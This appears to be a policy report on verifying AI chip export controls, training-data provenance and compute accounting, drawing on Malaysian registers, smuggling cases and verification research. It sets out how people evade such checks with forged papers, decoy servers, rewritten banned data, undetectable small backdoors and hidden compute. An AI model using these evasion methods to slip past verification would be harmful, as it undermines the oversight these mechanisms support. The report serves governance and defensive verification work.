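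Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

Two of the seven companies, MSFusion and Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, are Malaysian. The trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a data centre tenant that brought in its own servers and chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A register that relied on data centre operators could therefore have missed that hardware.

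When Johari announced the disclosure plan, he saw little reason to act if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that by 18 November the government was investigating the company but had received no evidence that any data centre tenant in Malaysia had re-exported chips in breach of US rules.

Investigators planned to look for re-exports in customs records, including shipping manifests and declarations, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. These records would show any re-exports that a company declared honestly. If they show none, the chips may still be in the building, or they may have been shipped under a false description. Officials could find out faster by comparing the servers in Speedmatrix's racks with a list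 of what it had imported, but the minister's statement to parliament suggests that they have no such list.

A complete register would help officials detect whether Megaspeed had shipped chips to China, because those chips would be missing from the data centre. It would not help them detect rentals to Chinese customers, because the rented chips would still be in their racks. For that, officials would need the provider's customer records or a compute audit.

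### Training data carried in suitcases

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

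They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. They also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid the attention of Malaysian customs. The year before, they had carried all their drives in one suitcase.

The company had first rented from the data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Nvidia and its sellers began checking more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to rent through a Malaysian one instead. The company set one up in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. Malaysia's company register therefore listed the customer, but the entry would not have shown an official that a Chinese AI developer was behind it.

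Huang and Lin don't name the chips or the developer. Servers of this kind often hold eight chips, so 300 of them would contain about 2,400. If they were H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, they could do this much work in 30 days:

2,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three-quarters of the compute in Beam's main training stage. At that rate, the servers would take four months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A group of 2,400 H100s is more than three times the limit in the US licensing rule of November 2026, so the data centre would probably need a licence for such a rental today.

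Under current and planned rules, each register would record a different part of the project:

| Register | Chips | Training data | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's planned law | Yes, if under US export controls | No | No |
| US rule of November 2026 | In suppliers' and data centres' own records | No | No |
| China's filing system | No | Origin and test results, if the public in China can use the model | No |
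| EU AI Act | No | Public summary, if the model is sold in Europe | Total compute, if also above 10^25 FLOP |

In March 2025, China's was the only one of these systems in force. If the company kept the model for its own use or sold it only to selected businesses, it may not have had to file in China either. There is a good chance that no government had any record of the data or the run.

A customs check on hard drives would not have closed the gap, because the data could also have been sent over the internet. The engineers flew because sending it that way could have taken months. Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but only about 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The finished model would be even easier to move because it was small enough to fit on one of the 60 drives.

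### Why electricity use can't give a chip count

Malaysia's plan includes the site's electricity use, which officials could compare with the declared number of chips. Electricity companies meter this use independently, but officials can't reliably calculate the number of chips from the readings.

An H100 or H200 has a rated power of 700 watts and a B200 of 1,000 watts. Suppose officials somehow know that 7 megawatts are reaching the chips at a site. This would match several different inventories:

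- 7,000 B200s at full power
- 10,000 H100s at full power
- 20,000 H100s at half power

Officials would see only the building's total electricity use, which also includes processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Tom's Hardware points out that they would need to know how the servers are set up and how efficiently the building uses power. A company may also import chips months before it installs them, so low electricity use doesn't prove that it sent them abroad. A smuggler could also keep consumption up by running older chips in place of the missing ones.

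The meter is still useful for finding large contradictions. If an operator declares 10,000 working H100s but the whole building draws half a megawatt, most of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else. This would be a good reason to send an inspector.

The government also plans to charge operators for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. The charge is meant to stop companies from reserving power years in advance, but it would also make it more expensive to use an empty data centre as cover for smuggling.

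### Serial numbers and inspections

If a register lists only the number of chips at each site, it is easy to cheat. An owner with 1,000 chips could declare 1,000 at each of two sites and move them from one to the other before each inspection. If the register also listed serial numbers, the inspector at the second site would notice that the chips were registered at the first.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. It would ideally include chips re-exported from one foreign country to another, but this would take help from resellers and foreign governments that may not want to give it. They rate six ways of checking where chips are:

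| Method | Rated effectiveness | In use for export controls? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | To some extent | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Cost, staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | To some extent | Faked video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | To some extent | Faked video |
| Random return requests | High | No | Needs a register and secure storage |
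| Signal delay | High | No | Works only once chips are installed |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. The "high" ratings for return requests and signal delay are predictions, since nobody has yet used either method to enforce export controls.

Before an on-site inspection, the company would send its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and proof that the chips had arrived. The inspector would then check a random sample. If 500 of a site's 5,000 chips were missing, a sample of 50 would include at least one missing chip more than 99 per cent of the time. If only 50 were missing, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. Inspections are therefore good at detecting large removals, but a company that removes a few chips at a time has a fair chance of escaping notice.

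The inspector also has to know that the equipment is real. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro showed auditors non-working copies of servers that were already on their way to China (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*).

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet, examine labels for tampering and check that the machines work. Someone could forge the serial number on a label, so the strongest test is to switch the chip on and verify its identity using a secret code stored inside it. This takes longer, so they would use serial numbers to screen a large group of chips and the electronic test to confirm a smaller group.

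Cameras reduce travel for auditors, but someone could replace the picture with an AI-generated video of a full server room. Each fixed camera could carry a digital certificate and stand in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. In a video tour, the auditor tells an employee where to point the camera and may ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Responses to unpredictable requests are harder to fake than a fixed view, although software that generates video in real time has weakened this protection.

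All of these inspections start from declared sites. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq during the 1980s also concentrated on confirming what the country had declared, which is partly why they missed a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspectors should also use other information about where undeclared equipment might be. In Malaysia, that could include electricity connections and import records for buildings that aren't on the list of data centres.

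### Asking owners to send chips back

The bureau could also check chips without sending an inspector. Under the proposal for random return requests, it would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check them and send them back. If a chip had gone to China, the owner would have very little time to retrieve it.

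A company that had lost 10 per cent of its chips could not meet a request for 20 randomly chosen chips about 88 per cent of the time. It might blame a late courier, so a missed deadline would lead to an investigation or an inspection, not directly to a penalty.

Data centres already remove chips when they fail. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, engineers replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The bureau could also lend spare chips to owners during the check. The embassies would have the harder job, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

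### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends it a message, the chip answers with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

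200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong, but it could be in Singapore, so a single server may not be enough to identify the country.

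An owner can delay the reply, which hides the chip's location but doesn't make it look closer. Faster connections are a more serious problem. Internet traffic often takes detours, so a checker has to allow extra time. If the checker accepted replies that took up to 40 milliseconds, a chip in Hong Kong with a direct private cable to Malaysia could pass as being in Malaysia. More landmark servers near high-risk countries would allow a stricter limit. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify the timings.

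Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. This is cheap compared with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the whole bureau in 2027, and chip makers could pay for it. But the method can't detect chips diverted during shipping or from a warehouse, because a chip can respond only when it is running and connected to a network.

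Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies the identity and location of its chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool and would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about as many as a single cluster at the reporting threshold of the cancelled Executive Order 14110 would contain.

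Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses the tool or switches it off, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. Nvidia could stop selling to that customer, but it would lose the revenue. A legal requirement would make the check depend less on the seller's willingness to act against its own customers.

Neither the signal test nor an inspection would have exposed the project with the hard drives, because both would have confirmed that the rented servers were in the Malaysian data centre where the engineers expected them.

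### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would turn some of these checks into law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

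The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including signal-based checks and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random. A company that knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips or build a convincing display beforehand. The department could solve this problem by requiring in its regulations that audits take place at short notice.

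The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection much harder to defend.

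As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but still has to pass this one.

The March version covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the final text is the same, it would probably not apply to chips already in Malaysian data centres that stay with the same owner. Malaysia would have to include those chips in its own register, and officials would first need to find out who imported them.

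## Proving which data a model was trained on

An entry in a dataset register doesn't by itself prove that a developer trained a model on the declared data and nothing else. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways for a developer to prove this. These methods can detect large omissions with modest overhead, but they can still miss small additions of data. Most tests have used models of no more than about 2 billion parameters.

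### Voluntary documentation

Developers can describe a dataset in several formats. A datasheet is a questionnaire in which the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses suit it. Croissant, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, records similar information in a form that software can read, and can include a checksum for each file. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards that cover where a dataset came from, how it was produced and what its licence allows.

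A regulator could use any of these as a registration form. The checksum would let an official confirm that two people have the same file, but not that a particular model was trained on it.

An honest description of training data can still be wrong. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Dolma, a large public collection of text. The collection has an open licence but some of the documents in it don't, so many people mistakenly believe that all of its contents are openly licensed. Mistakes can also arise when software detects a link to an open licence on a web page but can't tell whether the licence covers the article or only a photograph.

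Outsiders can try to infer a model's training data from its behaviour. In a membership inference test, they check whether the model handles a passage unusually well, which suggests that the passage was in the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that these tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a developer used a particular record, especially with large models. Better evidence has to come from the training run.

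### The training transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a "training transcript" of each run. The transcript contains the training settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals. Large projects already save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash.

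A segment is the data used to train a model between two checkpoints. A verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, can load the checkpoint at the start of a segment, train on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Researchers had already used this idea to settle who owned a model. Checking the data is harder, because a dishonest developer knows the real training run and may be willing to spend twice its cost to invent a false one.

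Shavit's main defence is to make the developer publish a cryptographic commitment before training, which is a short code computed from its data and settings. Finding a different file that produces the same code is practically impossible, unlike with the Adler32 checksums used at CERN. The developer doesn't yet know the model's final parameters, so it can't design a false dataset to fit them.

Shavit left the design of a secure protocol to others. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a practical version:

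1. The developer calculates a code for each item of data and combines the codes into a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed from the data and confirms that the starting parameters match.
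5. For every segment, the verifier tests whether the model remembers the declared data and whether its parameters changed by a normal amount.
6. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segments, plus some chosen at random, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed ties the training run to one exact dataset. If the developer deleted a single book from its declaration after training, the seed would change and produce a completely different data order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints. The developer also can't start from a model it has secretly trained on something else, because the starting parameters have to come from the seed.

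A transcript that passes these checks would also give a regulator a verified token count. With that and the number of parameters, the regulator could calculate training compute using the same formula that developers use in their declarations.

### Testing whether a model remembers the data

A model predicts text slightly better if it has recently trained on it. Choi and colleagues found that this effect is strongest at the first checkpoint after the model sees the text, and then fades. They measure it like this:

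memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on the declared text

The held-out text is part of the dataset, reserved for testing using the seed. If the developer skipped some of the declared data, the model should do no better on the skipped data than on the held-out text.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The memory effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. Using only 1 per cent of the data, the test could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared text in a segment.

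The test can't find undeclared additions, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 50 per cent more text from the same source to a single segment. In another, they added 5 per cent programming code from GitHub. The memory results looked normal both times, but the parameters had moved unusually far during that segment, so the verifier could tell which segment to check. Re-running it on the declared data alone gave a clearly different result from the saved checkpoint.

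Researchers have published several ways to forge transcripts, and Choi and colleagues designed their checks to catch all the practical ones known in 2023. They call the protocol an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure.

The memory tests are cheap. For each segment, the verifier runs the model on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the segment's data. Running a model takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text, so the total is:

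4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3% of the training compute

For the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this would be about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Re-running segments costs much more.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 10 of them are false. Each random draw has a 99 per cent chance of picking an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

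- with 100 draws: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%
- with 300 draws: 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

These figures are for a verifier that may draw the same segment twice. If it never repeats a segment, the chances rise slightly, to 65 and 97 per cent.

Re-running 100 segments takes a tenth of the original training compute. If the original run used 20,000 H100s for 30 days, the check would occupy the same machines for three days, or nine days for 300 segments. Shavit warned that developers would much more readily accept a check costing 1 per cent of their training budget than one costing 20 per cent.

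If only one segment is false, the verifier is less likely to find it. Checking 100 different segments would find it 10 per cent of the time, and checking 300 would find it 30 per cent of the time. In a run like Beam's main stage, that segment could hold about 24 billion tokens of text. The verifier can improve the odds by using the memory and parameter tests to pick out suspicious segments.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a code for all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. The segments are then drawn at random using a number that didn't exist until after publication, such as the code of the next block in a blockchain. The developer keeps the chosen segments and can delete the rest.

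Checkpoints are large, so being able to delete them matters. At 10 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 200-billion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes, and 1,000 of them take 2 petabytes. But *SciCheck* saves little space if the model is trained on its data in a single pass, as many language models are. The developer must then keep every checkpoint until that pass is over. Publishing the codes more often would solve this.

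Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because Choi and colleagues' protocol gives the verifier the developer's data, code and parameters. Shavit suggested using a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both sides have checked and that has no outside connections. The developer would first hand over only the codes for its files, and later load the files themselves onto the cluster. The cluster would check that the files match the codes, re-run the segments and report whether everything passed, so the verifier would never see the data. Shavit expected such clusters to be hard to maintain, since they would have to reproduce each developer's training setup.

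### Why an honest re-run may not match

Chips round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

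Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. These differences grow over many updates. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a re-run that ends close to the saved checkpoint, and they allow a larger gap in segments where the parameters moved further. If undeclared training data changes the model by less than this margin, the re-run won't expose it.

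In September 2026, the company Gensyn published a model that avoids the problem. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe fixing the order of every sum and of all the data so that different kinds of machine produce exactly the same result. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published code for that step. The comparison allows no margin of error, so even one altered document should produce a mismatch.

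Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. By the usual formula, this took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/850 of the compute for Beam's main stage. The exact method was about five times slower than ordinary training software on the same cluster. With the same slowdown, Beam's main stage would have taken about 110 days instead of 22.

Checking all 80,957 steps of Gensyn's training run would take a single H100 about 3.7 years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few. Volunteers can do this only because Gensyn released the entire dataset, which most commercial developers would refuse to do. A false step would also go undetected until someone happened to check it.

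### Checking updates during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assigns most of the verification work to the developer. Software on the developer's machines records every update to the model, with codes for the data used and for the parameters before and after the update. The software also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates during training. The verifier then checks the finished record on an ordinary processor, without repeating any training.

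On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this method reliably caught undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found could corrupt a model. Checking 1 per cent of updates would catch a developer that tampered with 300 of them about 95 per cent of the time, but would catch one that tampered with only 10 about 10 per cent of the time. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

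The record can also show that a developer did not use a particular piece of text, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an unsolved problem. The record covers every update, so if a verifier searches it for a passage from a novel or an exam and doesn't find it, the declared training didn't include that passage. The search requires the final parameters but not the full training dataset.

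The main weakness is that the software runs on machines that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate a sealed program that signs the record. That assumption may be good enough for a scientific leaderboard, their main use for the method, but a company facing a fine of billions of euros would have a much stronger reason to break the seal. A cryptographic proof could replace the sealed program, but it would be slower. Liu and Sharma's main speed tests used only one or two chips, so they don't show how fast the method would run on a cluster of thousands.

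*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the signing device in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret key and could no longer sign claims about training. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is feasible, but warn that early ones may be less secure. Chips already in data centres don't have such a case.

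### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a model resulted from running a declared training method on a committed dataset, without revealing the data or the model's parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training method has to be public, although many companies treat it as a trade secret.

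*zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first such proof for deep learning. According to Liu and Sharma, the proof takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is too slow for a large model with hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters.

Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They also leave the existing parameters unchanged and train small add-ons called adapters. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the sizes compare as follows:

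- full layer: 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million parameters
- smallest adapter tested: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters

The adapter is 256 times smaller. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapter fine-tuning the natural starting point for training proofs because most of the model stays fixed.

The developer first publishes codes that commit it to the original model, the dataset and the training settings. For each update to the model, it proves that the data came from the committed dataset and that the calculation followed the declared method. It then combines these proofs into one for the whole run. The proof can also enforce a quota, such as a maximum amount of text in one language, without revealing which documents the developer used.

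Proving each update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with 2,048-token texts, so a run of 10,000 updates would take about two to three and a half days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than a fifth of a second. The method replaces some calculations with simpler approximations, which made the model's predictions slightly worse.

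A regulator would still need other evidence about several points:

| What the proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every update used data from the committed dataset | Whether the dataset's labels for source and licence are true |
| Training started from a particular model | What data the original model had learned from |
| The training produced particular final parameters | Whether customers are using that version of the model |

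The labels are a particular problem for a dataset register. A developer could label pirated novels as licensed news articles, and the proof would still confirm that the developer had respected its quota for news. Someone would have to compare the labels with the documents or the publishers' contracts.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles larger models by proving how well a finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the texts, and the developer proves the score. This took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the time does not depend on how long the model was trained. An auditor could use the proof to check that a model has the abilities its developer advertises. The proof gives little evidence about the training data, because two models can reach the same score after learning from different texts.

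### Small additions, rewritten text and reinforcement learning

Sampling works best against large omissions, but some important violations involve very little text. A novel of 150,000 tokens would make up about six billionths of the data in Beam's main stage. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect copyright violations this small. It also can't find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a developer can create one with a few documents. Exact re-running could catch either, but only if the verifier checks a training step that used the text in question.

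Rewritten data is even harder, because the declaration can be completely accurate. Suppose a regulator bans a collection of hacking guides. A developer has another model rewrite each one, declares the new versions under a harmless name and trains on them. Any of the methods above that check training data would correctly confirm that the developer used the declared text. The codes for the new versions have nothing in common with those for the originals, and a search for the original wording would find nothing.

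The EU's data summary asks developers to name the models that produced their synthetic data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, and a developer could attach one to each synthetic document. These proofs can't show that the list of models is complete, because a dishonest developer could leave synthetic text unlabeled. To catch this, an official would have to read the declared data or use software that compares meaning instead of exact wording.

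Choi and colleagues' protocol can't handle the examples that a model generates during reinforcement learning. It calculates the seed from the data, so the data has to exist before training starts. It can handle new data that arrives in large batches, each with its own seed. Liu and Sharma's method may suit reinforcement learning better because it records each update as it happens, but they tested it only on ordinary language-model training.

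All these proofs cover only the training runs a developer declares. To show that it didn't secretly train another model on banned data, the developer would have to account for all its computing power.

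## Accounting for all the compute of a company or country

To rule out secret training runs, a verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, would estimate the total compute available to a developer, subtract the declared uses it had verified, and check whether the remainder was enough for a forbidden run. No company or government appears to have published a complete account of this kind.

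Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the method for agreements between rival states. The verifier has to confirm four things:

- The developer describes its declared work accurately.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large jobs.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

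A cheat would choose whichever check was weakest, so the whole account is only as reliable as that one.

Baker and colleagues limit the method to work that requires thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s take about two months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s for six months, or 438 million chip-hours. The verifier's account might look like this:

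| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training, verified | 180 million | 41% |
| Answering users' requests, verified | 190 million | 43% |
| Chips switched off | 46.1 million | 11% |
| Unexplained | 21.9 million | 5% |

The unexplained hours equal 5,000 chips running the whole time. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could do this much work:

5,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 15,768,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

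This is three times the European threshold and more than nine times the compute of Beam's main training stage. The verifier has explained 95 per cent of the company's chip time but still can't rule out a secret model trained with that much compute.

The result is an upper limit. If the missing hours were short gaps scattered across many machines, they would be of little use for a main training stage, but they would suit reinforcement learning better because it is easier to divide.

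### Larger fleets need more accurate accounts

The same percentage error hides more compute in a larger fleet. The table shows what share of six months' use would be enough for a hidden run, again at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Fleet | Total compute | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 6.2 × 10^25 | 16% | More than the whole fleet |
| 100,000 H100s | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.6% | 16% |
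| 1 million H100s | 6.2 × 10^27 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 10 million H100s | 6.2 × 10^28 | 0.016% | 0.16% |

In every row, 10^25 FLOP is the work of about 1,600 chips. A verifier would probably notice the unexplained use of 1,600 chips in a fleet of 10,000, but in a fleet of 10 million they are about one chip in 6,000. This makes a country's compute harder to account for than a company's. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would allow ten times the error, but the verifier might then miss smaller runs.

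Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a plant's opening stock of plutonium or uranium, adds deliveries, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because measurements are never exact and some material stays behind in pipes and equipment.

The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough to make a bomb. A 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, ten times that amount, at a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, but less than a kilogram at a plant that handled 80.

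Inspectors can't remeasure an hour of computing the way they can reweigh plutonium when the figures don't match, so they would depend on logs and sensor readings from the time. The IAEA also uses cameras that show whether they have been tampered with, and its inspectors check a plant's design during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing both at data centres.

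### Counting chip-hours

The simplest way to estimate the total is to put electricity meters on the servers and record when the chips are active. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

explained chip-hours = operations the work needs ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilisation, so that a developer can't gain hidden time by running its declared work more efficiently than it admits. But suppose a developer honestly declares a 10^25 FLOP run that took 7.0 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A verifier that assumes 50 per cent can explain only 5.6 million of those hours, and the remaining fifth looks suspicious.

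If the verifier assumes 40 per cent instead, a dishonest developer that achieves 50 per cent gains 1.4 million spare hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier has to choose between accusing inefficient developers and giving efficient ones room to cheat. Beam's engineers measured 18 per cent, so even assuming 40 per cent would leave more than half of the time on its main stage unexplained.

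Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help developers reach the assumed utilisation. This would reduce false alarms, but it could also give a rival country better training methods.

### Calculations that chips repeat

A verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare that with the number the declared work needs. These figures differ even when everyone is honest. As a model processes text during training, the chips produce intermediate results that they need again when they work backward from the error. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recompute them, which adds operations.

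*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the smaller figure because it counts each necessary operation once. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the multiplier from 6 to 8 and the total to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, so the example assumes more repetition than that.

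The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half the European threshold. If the verifier accepts recomputation as an explanation without checking it, a developer could claim to have repeated calculations when it had used the chips for something else. Two such claims could hide enough compute to train a model at the threshold. If the verifier rejects the explanation, a third of an honest developer's operations appear to be missing.

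Baker and colleagues would solve this by limiting how many operations a developer may perform for each one the model needs. The strictest limit would ban recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient. The problem is smaller for inference, where chips don't normally repeat calculations.

### Estimating operations from power use

The verifier also needs to count the operations without trusting the chips' own software. A power meter outside the machine seems a good place to start because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies widely.

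Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. They ran the same kind of calculation in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, a factor of about 25. Most of this difference came from the number format, but the energy still varied by a factor of two within one 16-bit format.

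They then calculated the most hidden work that a perfect power meter could fail to reveal, assuming that the developer really had done its declared work:

| What the verifier knows | Largest possible hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and the format of the declared work | 116% |
| The same, if hidden work uses the same format | 66% |
| The most additional checks they considered | 5.9% |

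Capacity here means what the machine could do at full speed in the format of the declared work. The first figure is above 100 per cent because hidden work could use a faster format.

These figures are upper limits because they combine the worst values of several measurements, which might not occur together. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. The additional checks include re-running the declared work under the same conditions in which the chip originally ran it.

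If the 5.9 per cent limit also applied to 100,000 H100s, it would allow up to 9 × 10^25 hidden operations in six months, nine times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The measurements come from A100s, so the percentage for newer machines could be higher or lower. It would have to be far lower for a power meter to rule out a training run at the threshold.

Power readings work better for the simpler task of checking whether a site that declares no large training is doing any. During training, power dips with each update, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

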